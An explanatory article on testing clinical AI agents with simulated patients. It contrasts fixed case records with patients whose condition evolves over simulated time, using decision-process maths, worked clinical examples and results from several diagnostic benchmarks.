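# Fixed case records and changing patients in simulated tests of clinical AI agents

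## How a simulated patient supplies findings to an AI agent

A clinical AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that chooses its own questions, tests and treatments during a medical encounter. Developers try such agents on simulated patients first. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, describes simulators as places where an agent can practise before it works with real patients. Some of the most prominent evidence about medical AI also comes from simulators. Two studies in *Nature* compared AI agents with physicians, one testing Mira, which was developed in Germany, and the other Google's Amie. Both agents reasoned about cases as well as the physicians did, and they did better on some aspects of diagnosis and treatment. All the patients were simulated and text-only, according to The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched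 or beat doctors on diagnosis*.

A traditional examination question sets out the whole case at once, whereas a simulated patient starts with a sentence or two and the agent has to find out the rest. Each symptom, sign, measurement or test result that the simulator then shows is a *released finding*. Some simulators copy released findings from a written case. Others compute them when the agent asks, from a patient whose condition has changed since the encounter began. A single finding looks the same either way, so the difference is easy to miss when reading a benchmark score.

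### One encounter, from complaint to score

In an invented example, a patient has pneumonia, an infection of the lungs, and her blood is carrying too little oxygen. At the start of the encounter, the agent learns that she is 67, has had a fever and a cough for three days, and now gets breathless walking across a room. Beyond that, it has only its instructions and a list of actions it may take.

An AI agent can ask a simulated patient how long she has smoked, or it can request a measurement. Suppose it requests her oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in her blood that is carrying oxygen. A nurse reads this from a clip on the finger. Healthy adults usually show 95% or more, but her reading is 90%.

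*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) divides a written case among several language models. One plays the patient and has the history and symptoms, another reports measurements and has the examination findings, and a moderator has the correct diagnosis. The agent under test receives only an objective. In the 2024 preprint, the agent orders a test with a written command, and the measurement model searches for the result in its part of the file, which already includes the vital signs.

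Simulations differ in how they respond when an agent orders a test that has no result in the case file, and the choice affects what the agent can infer. The measurement model in the preprint replies that the readings are normal, so an agent that orders a test the case author never thought of is reassured by an invented result. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which builds its cases from hospital records, returns nothing for a test that is not on record. This is more honest, but it also reveals that the treating doctors did not order the test, which the agent could not learn from a real laboratory.

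An oxygen saturation of 90%, together with fever and cough, suggests pneumonia, so the agent might request a chest X-ray, see a shadow on one lung, and order oxygen and antibiotics. Each request returns a finding that influences the next request. This continues until the agent reaches a conclusion or a limit, which Schmidgall and colleagues set at 20 interactions with the patient and measurement models.

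The AgentClinic moderator compares the agent's final diagnosis with the one in the file and marks it right or wrong. Other simulators grade more of the encounter. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) proposes a simulated emergency department called the Clinical Environment Simulator. A language model scores each patient's care there from 1 to 5 on four measures: the diagnosis, the critical actions (the tests and treatments that the case lists as necessary), their timeliness, and the disposition (where the patient goes next). In a pneumonia case, an agent that gives the correct diagnosis but no treatment would pass the moderator's check and do badly on critical actions.

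### The same request, answered two ways

So far the agent has asked for the saturation once. Suppose it asks again later, as any nurse or doctor would.

A *fixed case record* is a written case whose facts stay the same whatever the agent does and whenever it asks. When the agent asks for the patient's oxygen saturation, the simulator looks up the entry and might return 90%. It returns the same value after the agent has given oxygen, and again two hours later.

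A simulator with an *evolving patient state* must also maintain a *hidden state*, the patient's true condition, which the agent sees only through released findings. For this patient, the hidden state might include how far the infection has spread, how well her lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and which treatments have begun to work. The *patient model* updates that state, and can be a set of rules, a system of equations, a trained network or a language model. A *simulated clock* measures the time that passes inside the simulator as the agent acts or waits. Doctors taking the last part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) also work with a simulated clock, and USMLE's *Inside Step 3 CCS* (2022), a training video, begins by distinguishing simulated time from the real time the candidate spends at the keyboard. When the agent requests an oxygen saturation reading, the simulator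 calculates it from the patient's state at that simulated minute.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asclepius*, give timings for the Clinical Environment Simulator. Each turn takes five simulated minutes. A patient with community-acquired pneumonia who is inadequately treated begins to worsen after a hidden *deterioration threshold*, which the simulator sets at random between 90 and 120 simulated minutes. Extra oxygen takes effect in 5 to 10 minutes and antibiotics in 15 to 30.

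A crude patient model within those timings is enough for an illustration. Put the threshold at 100 minutes. Without treatment the saturation stays at 90% until then and afterwards drops one point every five minutes. Oxygen adds four points, starting ten minutes after the agent orders it. Antibiotics given before the threshold prevent the decline. (The sizes of these effects are made up, and a serious model would also let the patient recover.)

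| Minute of the request | Fixed record, whatever the treatment | Evolving state, no treatment | Evolving state, oxygen at minute 10 | Evolving state, oxygen at minute 10 and antibiotics at minute 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 90% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| 120 | 90% | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| 140 | 90% | 82% | 86% | 94% |

The oxygen saturation of the patient who receives oxygen but no antibiotics is 90% at both minute 5 and minute 120, but her hidden state is worse at minute 120. At minute 5 she is breathing ordinary air, while at minute 120 she is on oxygen and would have a reading of 86% without it. An agent can't detect this decline from the latest reading alone, but it can if it also takes into account that it started oxygen at minute 10 and saw a reading of 94% at minute 30.

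For the first 100 minutes, however, the untreated patient gives the same findings as the fixed record. An agent that checks the saturation once in that period and then names a diagnosis would have the same encounter in both simulators. The simulators differ only after more time or treatment, so a changing patient adds little to a test that ends at the diagnosis.

Repeating a measurement on a fixed record is redundant before treatment, but afterwards it can mislead the agent. At minute 30, the agent has given oxygen and checks whether it worked. The record still returns 90%, which suggests that the oxygen has failed. A cautious agent might then move to a more invasive form of breathing support. Its reasoning would be sound, but the reading doesn't reflect the treatment.

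### Withheld facts and changing facts

Simulators can differ in whether they withhold findings until the agent requests them and in whether the facts behind those findings can change. These two properties are easy to confuse, and the literature uses words such as "interactive", "dynamic" and "sequential" for both.

Schmidgall and colleagues write that their diagnostic challenges "are not static QAs". This is true in that the agent has to seek out findings that an examination question would have supplied, but the patient's case is still fixed. Similarly, *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) objects to training language models on "complete, fixed patient records", but the harm it describes, the reduction of a many-step diagnosis to a single step, comes from the records being complete. A fixed record could still require many steps if the simulator released it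 one piece at a time.

Some simulators are designed to keep the facts they withhold from changing. In *CP-Env* (2025), which sends agents through a simulated hospital, the prompt instructs the language model playing the patient to answer from a supplied case and to volunteer nothing the doctor has not asked about. The patient in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* works only from material loaded at the start (the complaint, a summary of the history and, where available, the patient's medicines) and may not introduce symptoms or findings that this material does not support. These precautions are sensible because a patient that improvises could present different illnesses to different agents. They also rule out any improvement or decline that the case does not already contain.

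*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) is roughly right to describe AgentClinic as an environment in which agents request information, and the Clinical Environment Simulator as an extension that also models beds, staff, equipment and changes in the patient's state.

A simulated patient can seem to change even when the case record is fixed. The language model playing our pneumonia patient may describe her breathlessness in new words each time, and a research group may put a different model in the role, as *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* does with GPT-4o-mini, but the saturation on file is still 90%. If the model contradicts the file, that is an error in the simulation, not a change in her illness. Two agents may also end up with different findings because each saw a different part of the same record. One may have ordered an X-ray and the other a blood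 count, but each test would have given the same result whoever ordered it and whenever.

A record with dated entries is the hardest kind to classify as fixed or changing. Suppose a real patient's chart shows an oxygen saturation of 90% on Monday and 95% on Tuesday, and the simulator moves on to Tuesday once the agent has submitted Monday's decisions. The saturation rose because the patient's real doctors gave antibiotics, so the agent would find 95% on Tuesday even if it had forgotten to order them.

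The opposite combination is possible too. A bedside monitor that displayed the saturation continuously would show changing facts and withhold none of them.

### Where the findings come from

Researchers have used, or could use, six kinds of source to answer the request for saturation. With a *fixed written case*, an author writes 90% into a file, often based on an examination question or a hospital record, and the simulator returns it on request. A *staged case* moves forward through prepared steps, whether or not the agent's treatment would have led there. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides recorded hospital admissions into such steps and reveals the next step and its evidence only after the agent takes an action that meets the current step's prerequisites.

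Simulators built to teach or examine human doctors and nurses can also be used with an AI agent in the learner's place. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) connects Google's Gemini Pro 2.5 to one of them, BodyInteract. Physiological equations compute the patient's oxygen saturation from quantities such as the oxygen in the air she breathes and the flow of blood through her lungs. Models trained on the records of many earlier patients estimate what is likely to happen to this one. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* gives the example of EHR2Path, which forecasts a patient's course through hospital. Language models can also generate the patient's course directly. In the Clinical Environment Simulator, GPT-4.1 writes new vital signs, examination findings and test results as the shift goes on.

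How far a reading can be trusted depends on its source. An oxygen saturation of 90% in a hospital record was measured with a pulse oximeter on a real patient. A reading of 86% after a missed antibiotic is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on the patient model that produced it.

### When the agent acts on its own orders

If a doctor approves each order before it takes effect, the doctor can catch the agent's mistakes before they reach the patient. Without that approval, a mistake changes the patient's condition, so what the agent sees afterwards depends partly on what it did earlier. The agent that forgot antibiotics at minute 20 faces an oxygen saturation of 86% at minute 140. It now has to notice the decline, work out whether the illness, a missing drug or something it gave is responsible, and correct the problem. A fixed record can show whether the agent orders antibiotics, provided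 the scoring checks for them, but it cannot present the agent with the effects of leaving them out.

Yuan and colleagues describe an encounter in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 correctly diagnosed atrial flutter, an abnormal heart rhythm, in a patient with a dangerously fast pulse. The agent ordered fluids and heparin, which prevents clots, but nothing to slow the heart. Over the following turns, the heart rate rose from 135 to 153 beats a minute and the oxygen saturation fell from 95% to 86%. Yuan and colleagues consider these changes consistent with the uncontrolled rhythm and with giving fluids to a patient whose heart and lungs were already vulnerable. If so, the agent's own decisions partly caused the low oxygen it then had to interpret. In another run, a separate component checked for missing treatments, and the same patient received a drug to slow the heart. The pulse came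 down and the oxygen level stabilised. Both runs reached the right diagnosis, so a test that scored only the diagnosis would have rated them equally, but on critical actions the first run scored 1 out of 5 and the second scored 5.

This result comes from one patient and a single run of each system. GPT-4.1 generated the physiology, so the fall to 86% is a language model's prediction of what would happen to such a patient. Still, medicine already tests people on this skill. USMLE's *Step 3 Common Questions* lists modifying treatment and monitoring the patient over simulated time among a candidate's responsibilities, and USMLE's *computer based case simulations* warns that the patient's condition may change because of the underlying illness, the candidate's management, or both. AgentClinic takes many of its cases from the same licensing examination, but it uses the written questions, in which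 the patient's condition does not change.

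## What can be learned from a fixed case and from a patient who changes

In a fixed case record, a released finding *o* depends only on the request *q*:

o = f(q)

With an evolving patient state, the finding also depends on the hidden state *s* at the time *t* of the request:

oₜ = g(q, sₜ)

The next state, sₜ₊₁, depends on the present state, the agent's action aₜ, and sometimes chance. For the pneumonia patient described earlier, f gives an oxygen saturation of 90% at any minute. The function g gives 94% at minute 30 if she started oxygen at minute 10, because her state by then includes the oxygen.

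The formula for the fixed record includes no time or state. This explains most of what an agent can't learn from a fixed case, and most of what testers can't learn about an agent from one.

### The decision model

Researchers who build clinical simulators usually describe the encounter as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a general model of someone who has to act on a situation they can see only in part. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action, so the present state must include anything in the patient's past that still matters. The standard definition, as given in *Bridging Commonsense Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning via a Probabilistic Action Language* (2019), a paper on automated planning, has seven parts.

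| Part | Meaning | In the pneumonia case |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | Every condition the patient could be in | How far the infection has spread, how well her lungs work, which drugs are acting |
| A, actions | Everything the agent can do | Ask, examine, order a test, treat, wait, give a diagnosis |
| T, transition probabilities | The chance of moving from one state to another after an action | The chance that the infection has spread by the next turn if she gets no antibiotics |
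| Ω, observations | Everything the agent could see | A saturation reading, an X-ray report, an answer |
| O, observation probabilities | The chance of each observation, given the state and the action | The chance that the clip on her finger reads 90% when the true value is 91% |
| R, rewards | The value of taking an action in a state | Credit for stabilising her, a charge for each test |
| γ, discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | Recovery today is worth more than recovery next week |

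A request is one kind of action, and O is a more general version of g that allows for errors in measurement.

Because the agent can't see the state, the best it can do is hold a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each state the patient might be in. After the agent takes action a and observes o, its new belief in any state s′ should be

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum updates the agent's old belief to allow for changes in the patient. It multiplies the belief in each state she might have been in by the chance that she has since moved from that state to s′, then adds the products. The O term weights this total by how likely the agent's observation would be if she were in s′, and η rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

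Agents built on language models don't do this calculation, and their developers don't expect them to. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making*, Meincke and colleagues use the decision model to interpret what an agent does, without trying to solve it. The states are conditions such as "severe pneumonia with hypoxia", and the actions are to gather information, to treat, or to stop and diagnose. The reward is mostly for stabilising the patient, with penalties that accumulate for time, money and neglected communication. They report these penalties separately, without fixing their relative weights.

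### A POMDP whose patient stays the same

The same model also describes fixed cases. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark Med-Inquire as a POMDP whose hidden state is the complete case file. The agent may question a patient model, order tests from an examination model, or submit a diagnosis, and none of these actions alters the file. The POMDP still has transition probabilities, but they always keep the patient in the same state.

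In other benchmarks the state changes, although the patient doesn't. The hidden state in *TrustMed-RL* (2026) combines the case information with the conversation so far, the evidence, the phase of the consultation and the remaining budget of questions and tests. Only the case information has no time subscript, so it stays fixed while the rest can change. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has the agent work in an electronic health record and defines the state as the record's contents. Ordering a drug changes the state by adding a prescription to the record, while looking up a result doesn't change it. The definition has no step in which the drug affects the patient.

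In *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) set a stricter condition, that a patient simulator must predict the patient's next state from her current state and the treatment. They exclude programs that generate realistic medical histories but can't predict how a patient's health would respond to a given decision. A fixed case record would also fail this condition. Calling a benchmark a POMDP doesn't establish that its patient changes, so a reader needs to check what the transition function acts on.

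### What follows when the facts are fixed

If the patient never changes state, the sum in the belief formula reduces to the old belief, and the update becomes

b′(s) = η · O(o | s, a) · b(s)

The calculation is even simpler for a written case. We can treat the agent as holding a set of possible case files, one of which is the real one. Each answer rules out the files that disagree with it. This has consequences for the order of requests, repeated tests, waiting and treatment.

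An agent that requests an X-ray and then a blood count ends up with the same belief as one that requests them in the reverse order, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Order can still affect efficiency, since an agent that begins with the most informative question may be able to stop earlier.

Repeating a test on a fixed case record doesn't help the agent rule out any more possible cases, because the simulator returns the same stored result, including any measurement error. Repeating a test on a real patient can add information even when the patient's condition is stable. Blood pressure, for example, varies between readings even in healthy people, so diagnosing hypertension may require several measurements over time.

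If the agent waits an hour in a fixed case, it sees nothing new and the patient gets no worse. Waiting lowers the agent's score only if the scoring rules penalize delay.

**Treatment.** An order for antibiotics may earn marks, but it changes no finding, so the agent can't learn anything from how the patient responds.

These results hold for findings that come straight from the file, but they can fail when a language model plays the patient. When the file in Med-Inquire lacks a detail the agent asks about, the patient model makes up a plausible answer that fits both the true diagnosis and the conversation so far. The answer can depend on what the agent asked earlier, so the order of questions may matter after all. Because the model has to keep to the correct diagnosis, its answer may also point to that diagnosis more clearly than a real patient's would. He and colleagues are more careful with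 tests, for which the examination model returns "not available" if a result isn't on file.

Meincke and colleagues find three related assumptions in two well-known projects, Google's diagnostic conversation system AMIE and the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which Microsoft researchers built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The assumptions are that delay carries no penalty, that the patient gets neither better nor worse over time, and that test results are always available by the next turn.

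A fixed record requires only one of these assumptions, that the patient is stable. Its designer could still penalise each simulated minute and hold back an X-ray report until 30 minutes after the order. In practice, the assumptions tend to occur together. If the patient can't deteriorate, the designer has little reason to penalise delay, and if delay isn't penalised, the time a test takes doesn't matter. Yuan and colleagues describe the same pattern when they call earlier clinical agents and benchmarks "single-patient and untimed". Response to treatment is a separate question, since a patient could be stable until someone gives her a drug.

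When a patient changes, findings also go out of date. Liventsev and colleagues built this into Auto-ALS, a simulated emergency based on a program for training junior health workers. Auto-ALS gives the agent the most recent result of each examination, with a weight that shrinks exponentially as the result ages. After one time step a result has 37% of its original weight, and after three steps 5%. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it discards trends such as the pneumonia patient's fall in saturation from 94% to 90% while on oxygen.

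### Two tests and a deadline

Doctors often have to decide whether to order tests together or one after another. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe any real disease.

A patient will begin to deteriorate between 30 and 60 minutes after arrival, with every moment in that interval equally likely. The agent needs the results of two tests before it can choose a treatment. One test takes 30 minutes and the other takes 25. Treatment is too late if it starts after the patient begins to deteriorate.

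An agent that orders one test, reads the result and then orders the other has both results at minute 55. The chance that the patient has already begun to deteriorate is

(55 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 25/30 = 5/6

so treatment comes too late in about 83% of cases. An agent that orders both tests on arrival has both results at minute 30, and is never too late. Within the half-hour window, each minute of delay adds about 3.3 percentage points to the risk. If the second agent spent its first six minutes on history-taking before ordering the same two tests, it would be late in 20% of cases.

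In a fixed case, both agents receive the same two results and can reach the same diagnosis. If they do, a scorer that looks at the diagnosis gives them equal marks. In Med-Inquire, the agent takes one action per turn and each order names one test, so it can't order both tests at once.

Charging for tests can make matters worse. An agent that orders tests one at a time can skip the second if the first settles the question, so its average bill is lower. This is good practice for a patient whose knee has been sore since spring, but dangerous for the patient in this example. A scorer that charges for tests and ignores elapsed time would still give it a higher score than ordering the tests together.

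A benchmark designer could solve much of this without simulating physiology, by giving each diagnostic test a duration, keeping a clock, and deducting marks when treatment starts after a deadline. But because the patient's findings would stay fixed, the agent would see no sign that it was running late. In a patient whose condition changes, a falling blood pressure at minute 40 might persuade a good doctor to treat with only one test result back.

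### Waiting as a diagnostic test

Delay can help with diagnosis, and general practitioners use it deliberately. As *Test of time* (Almond and Summerton, 2009) describes, the doctor makes a careful first assessment, sends the patient home, and reassesses her after a period chosen in advance. By then the symptom may have gone, stayed the same or become worse, or new symptoms may have appeared, and each outcome is evidence about the cause.

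Waiting works because many complaints clear up without help. Almond and Summerton cite a study of 500 patients with common symptoms, in which 70% had improved after two weeks and 60% of the remainder had improved at three months, for a total of 88%. Testing all of them on the first day would have produced many false alarms, some of which would have led to further tests. For a single enlarged lymph node with no sign of infection or other worrying feature, they report that doctors usually wait four to six weeks before considering a biopsy.

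Irving and Holden (2013), in *The time-efficiency principle*, argue that being able to test and retest greatly increases diagnostic certainty where serious disease is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of patients with a certain complaint have a serious illness, and a test is right 80% of the time in both the sick and the well. One positive result raises the probability of serious illness from 2% to about 7.5%. A second positive result a week later raises it to about 25%, if the errors in the two tests are independent. Often they won't be entirely independent, but the illness may also have become easier to detect by then.

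With a fixed record, the second result is a copy of the first, so the probability should stay at 7.5%. An agent that treats the copy as new evidence would wrongly raise the probability to 25%.

Most of the pitfalls that Almond and Summerton list concern judgement about time. Symptoms may not yet be distinctive. In the first four to six hours of meningococcal disease, a dangerous bacterial infection, children may show only fever, poor feeding and irritability. The interval has to suit the illness, since meningitis can worsen in hours, while a child with viral gastroenteritis may become dehydrated over days. A doctor who knows there will be another appointment may be tempted to skimp on the first examination, and the earlier findings may sway the doctor's judgement at the second. Some patients never come back. Waiting is also the wrong choice when a patient has "red flag" symptoms, which call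 for immediate referral.

An examiner could ask an agent to write a follow-up plan for a fixed case and have doctors grade it, including its follow-up interval and list of warning signs. But the agent could never carry out the plan and see whether the patient recovered or came back worse. Fixed cases also give the agent a reason to over-investigate, because waiting produces no information and the agent can learn more only by asking another question or ordering another test.

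### Treatment as a diagnostic test

A treatment can also be evidence about the diagnosis. In another illustrative example, a patient has either illness A or illness B, and the agent considers them equally likely. A drug is followed by improvement in 80% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. If the patient improves, the probability of A becomes

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

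If she doesn't improve, the same calculation with 0.2 and 0.8 swapped gives 20%. One dose therefore moves the agent's estimate from 50% to either 80% or 20%, as large a change as many laboratory tests produce.

In a fixed case, the probability of A should stay at 50%, because the agent has learned nothing new. But the record still contains the original complaint, and an agent that reads this as a failure to respond will lower the probability to 20%. Since 80% of patients with A would have improved, this reasonable inference leads the agent away from the right diagnosis for most of them.

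Glasziou, Rose and colleagues (2009), in *Diagnosis using "test of treatment"*, say doctors should rely on this method when one diagnosis is already very probable, the treatment works for most people who have it, and the doctor can measure a short-term outcome. Their examples include a trial of steroids to see whether a patient's narrowed airways can reopen. They consider such tests more useful in chronic or recurrent conditions than in acute ones, which limits how far the argument applies to simulated emergency departments. They also describe an unplanned version, in which a treatment fails to work as expected and the doctor has to reconsider the diagnosis, and this can happen in any setting, including an emergency.

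Improvement after a treatment doesn't prove that the treatment caused it. Glasziou and colleagues name spontaneous recovery and placebo effects as sources of false positives. Suppose that half of all patients in the example above would get better over the same period anyway, whichever illness they have and whether or not the drug would help them. Improvement now follows in 90% of patients with A and 60% of those with B, so the probability of A after improvement is only 60%. Natural recovery makes improvement weaker evidence for A in this example, but the probability of A after no improvement remains 20%.

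A drug that relieves many conditions has a similar weakness. If it helps 80% of patients with either of two illnesses, an agent that gave each illness a 50% chance should still do so after the patient improves. Extra oxygen, for example, will usually raise a low saturation whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure, so the higher reading is welcome but does little to distinguish the two.

False negatives occur when the dose is too small, the course is too short or the patient is resistant to the drug. An agent may therefore abandon a correct diagnosis because one antibiotic failed, when a different one might have worked.

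Glasziou and colleagues note that nobody has measured the accuracy of most tests of treatment, but they report combined results from five randomised trials that used acid-suppressing drugs to test for gastro-oesophageal reflux, the leakage of stomach acid into the gullet. Compared with 24-hour acid monitoring, the drug test had an average sensitivity of 78% (the share of patients with reflux who responded) and a specificity of 54% (the share of patients without reflux who didn't respond). For a patient with an even chance of reflux, a response raises the probability to about 63%, and no response lowers it to about 29%. This test is much weaker than the one with the invented drug above.

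They recommend more rigorous designs where the patient's condition allows. A doctor can take several measurements before treatment, use objective or blinded measurements, or withdraw the drug and reintroduce it. One patient suspected that theophylline was making their asthma worse, and a trial with three periods on the drug and three on placebo confirmed it. A simulator could test whether an agent thinks to withdraw and reintroduce a drug, but only if the patient model can show symptoms returning when the drug stops, which a model that allows only improvement can't do.

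Response also matters in acute care, where it guides treatment more than diagnosis. Doctors treating *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection, measure blood lactate and repeat the test if the level is high. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues, 2026), a review of early sepsis care, reports that lactate which stays high or rises during the first 24 hours is consistently associated with higher mortality. The useful finding is the change between two readings, which a fixed record can't produce.

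### When treatment destroys the evidence

Sepsis also provides a well-measured example of the opposite problem. To identify the microbe responsible, a laboratory incubates samples of the patient's blood and checks whether anything grows. The result of this *blood culture* helps doctors replace a broad antibiotic with one that targets the infection. But antibiotics kill bacteria, so a sample taken after the first dose may grow nothing.

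In *Blood Culture Results Before and After Antimicrobial Administration* (2019), Cheng, Stenstrom and colleagues measured the loss. They recruited adults with severe signs of sepsis at seven emergency departments in Canada and the United States between 2013 and 2018. They took blood from each patient before the first antibiotic and again afterwards, so they could compare results within the same patient. The second sample came a median of 70 minutes after treatment began.

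Among the 325 patients, 102 (31.4%) had a positive culture before antibiotics and 63 (19.4%) had one afterwards. Measured against the earlier cultures, the later ones had a sensitivity of 52.9%, meaning they missed almost half of the infections the earlier ones had found. Including cultures from other sites, such as urine and sputum, raised the sensitivity to 67.6%.

Sensitivity was 64% for samples taken 30 to 60 minutes after the antibiotic, 46% between one and two hours, and 43% between two and four hours. These groups contained different patients, and the last had only 21 whose first culture was positive, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

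Two cultures from the same person can disagree by chance, and Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group that gave a second sample without receiving antibiotics. But chance alone should produce about as many new positives as lost ones, and in this study 43 patients went from positive to negative while only 4 went the other way. The design can't fully separate the effect of the antibiotic from that of everything else that happened in the same hour, and two of the hospitals collected fewer samples after treatment than before. Still, antibiotics kill bacteria, and it is hard to think of a better explanation for a difference that large.

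A second study supports this. According to the review *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit*, Scheer and colleagues followed 599 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock at one centre. Cultures were positive in 50.6% of those sampled before antibiotics and 27.7% of those sampled after. This comparison is mostly between different patients, who may have differed in other ways. But 35 patients were sampled both before and after, and their positive cultures fell from 20 to 9.

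Whether to take blood cultures before giving antibiotics depends on how ill the patient is. De Pascale and colleagues report that the 2026 international guidelines recommend taking cultures as soon as possible, ideally before antibiotics, provided this doesn't delay treatment long enough to matter to the patient. A patient in septic shock needs antibiotics immediately. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the guidelines allow a rapid investigation first, with treatment within three hours if infection still seems the most likely cause.

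In a fixed case, the culture grows the same bacterium whether the agent orders it before or after the antibiotic. An examiner could check the log and take off marks for the wrong order. With a patient who changes, giving the antibiotic first might make the culture negative. One agent might then conclude that there was no infection and stop the antibiotic, while a more careful one would distrust the result because it had given the drug an hour earlier. In the fixed case, this difference wouldn't show, because both agents would get a positive culture and behave identically.

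A changing patient doesn't guarantee a better test. If a simulator updates the pulse and blood pressure but copies culture results from a file, those results won't change with the patient's condition, just as they wouldn't in a fixed record. The model's designers have to anticipate which parts of the patient's state affect each finding and build in those connections.

### What fixed cases do well

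Much of diagnosis takes place before the patient's condition has had time to change. A fixed case can therefore test whether an agent chooses useful questions, recognises what the answers mean, and decides well when it knows enough to stop. Med-Inquire grades each diagnosis from 0 to 100 and reports the grade alongside the number of turns and the total cost of the encounter. These measures can distinguish an agent that reaches the right answer with a few cheap questions from one that orders every scan available. The costs come from a table that other researchers can replace with their own.

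Fixed facts can also be used to assess treatment to some extent. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses expert-validated general-practice records and rewards agents for both diagnosis and treatment, while accounting for test costs and unsafe actions. If an agent prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy, evaluators can identify the error without simulating the allergic reaction.

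The strongest argument for fixed records is that every agent faces identical facts. If two agents order the same blood count, they get the same numbers, so any difference in their conclusions comes from the agents themselves or from random variation in their output. With a changing patient, agents are harder to compare after their decisions first differ. An agent that treats early may never see the patient deteriorate, so it isn't tested on handling that deterioration. Luck can also affect the results. In the timing example, an agent that orders its tests one after another still treats in time in one case out of six, so on a handful of patients it could beat an agent with the better plan. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving every agent the same random thresholds and running many patients, but this costs more.

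The patient model may also be inaccurate. Liventsev and colleagues warn that developers who know current medical practice may build simulators that reward it and penalise the alternatives, regardless of how those alternatives would affect a real patient. Expectations can also shape a fixed record, especially the choice of the correct answer, but a fixed record doesn't require anyone to predict what would have happened under another treatment. A fixed record is better for testing whether an agent can recognise pneumonia from the findings of the first ten minutes.

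## Experiments in which findings come from a fixed written case

A developer turns a written case into an interactive test by dividing the case's facts among a simulated patient, a source of examination and test results, and a grader. The agent then has to request the information it needs.

Hager and colleagues published MIMIC-CDM, an early benchmark of this kind, in 2024. It used the hospital records of 2,400 real patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis or pancreatitis. A language model read the patient's history and then requested examinations, blood tests and scans. The open models of the time, mostly descendants of Llama 2, diagnosed less accurately than doctors. Their answers also varied with the order in which they received the same information, though the order should make no difference when the patient's condition is not changing.

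### AgentClinic

The 2024 preprint of *AgentClinic* started from diagnostic questions in the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4 rewrote each question as a structured file, which the researchers checked by hand. One file describes a 45-year-old man who became breathless and felt tightness across his chest while walking his dog. The model playing him is also given the details that the pain eases when he sits down and that he smokes half a pack a day. The measurement model is given a heart rate of 102, a normal electrocardiogram, a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) and a CT scan showing a clot in the right lung. The agent is told only to evaluate a patient with chest pain and shortness of breath. Ordering the D-dimer and then the scan would lead it to pulmonary embolism, the diagnosis on file.

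On 215 such cases, with GPT-4 playing the patient, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% correctly, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. The project page for the 2026 journal version of *AgentClinic* compares 11 models and reports that physicians did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but some of the findings concern the test itself, such as the effect of the number of interactions allowed. GPT-4 scored 25% with 10 interactions, where it sometimes gave no diagnosis at all, 38% with 15 and 52% with 20. Its accuracy then fell to 48% with 25 interactions and 43% with 30, which the preprint attributes to the growing length of the conversation. With 215 cases the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the drop may partly be noise.

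The preprint's best-known result is that accuracy on the exam questions can fall to below a tenth of its original level in the interactive format. This format withholds the facts, but it also removes the list of possible answers from which a model picks in the original exam, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how badly the models gather evidence.

A cleaner comparison in the same preprint used 120 image-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with no answer options in either condition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.2% when it received the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to ask for it. GPT-4's score fell from 27.7% to 25.4%. These differences are small, but the agent only had to think to request one image. Newer agent systems reached 29.2% on AgentClinic's journal cases in February 2026, according to *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical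 decision tasks*.

### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a harder test from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A model called the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) has the whole file, including the diagnosis, and releases findings under rules that doctors helped to write. The agent has to name a specific test, so a request for a complete blood count gets an answer but a request for "blood work" doesn't. If one finding would settle the diagnosis, the gatekeeper reveals it only when the agent orders the exact test that shows it. Another model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, on the grounds that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

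The benchmark also tracks the cost of care. Each visit costs $300, regardless of how many questions the agent asks, and a language model matches each test to a billing code and a price from a large US health system's 2023 list. On its own, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. Nori and colleagues then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis and another against expensive tests. This system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of about $2,400. With several panels working in parallel, it reached 85.5% at an average cost of $7,184.

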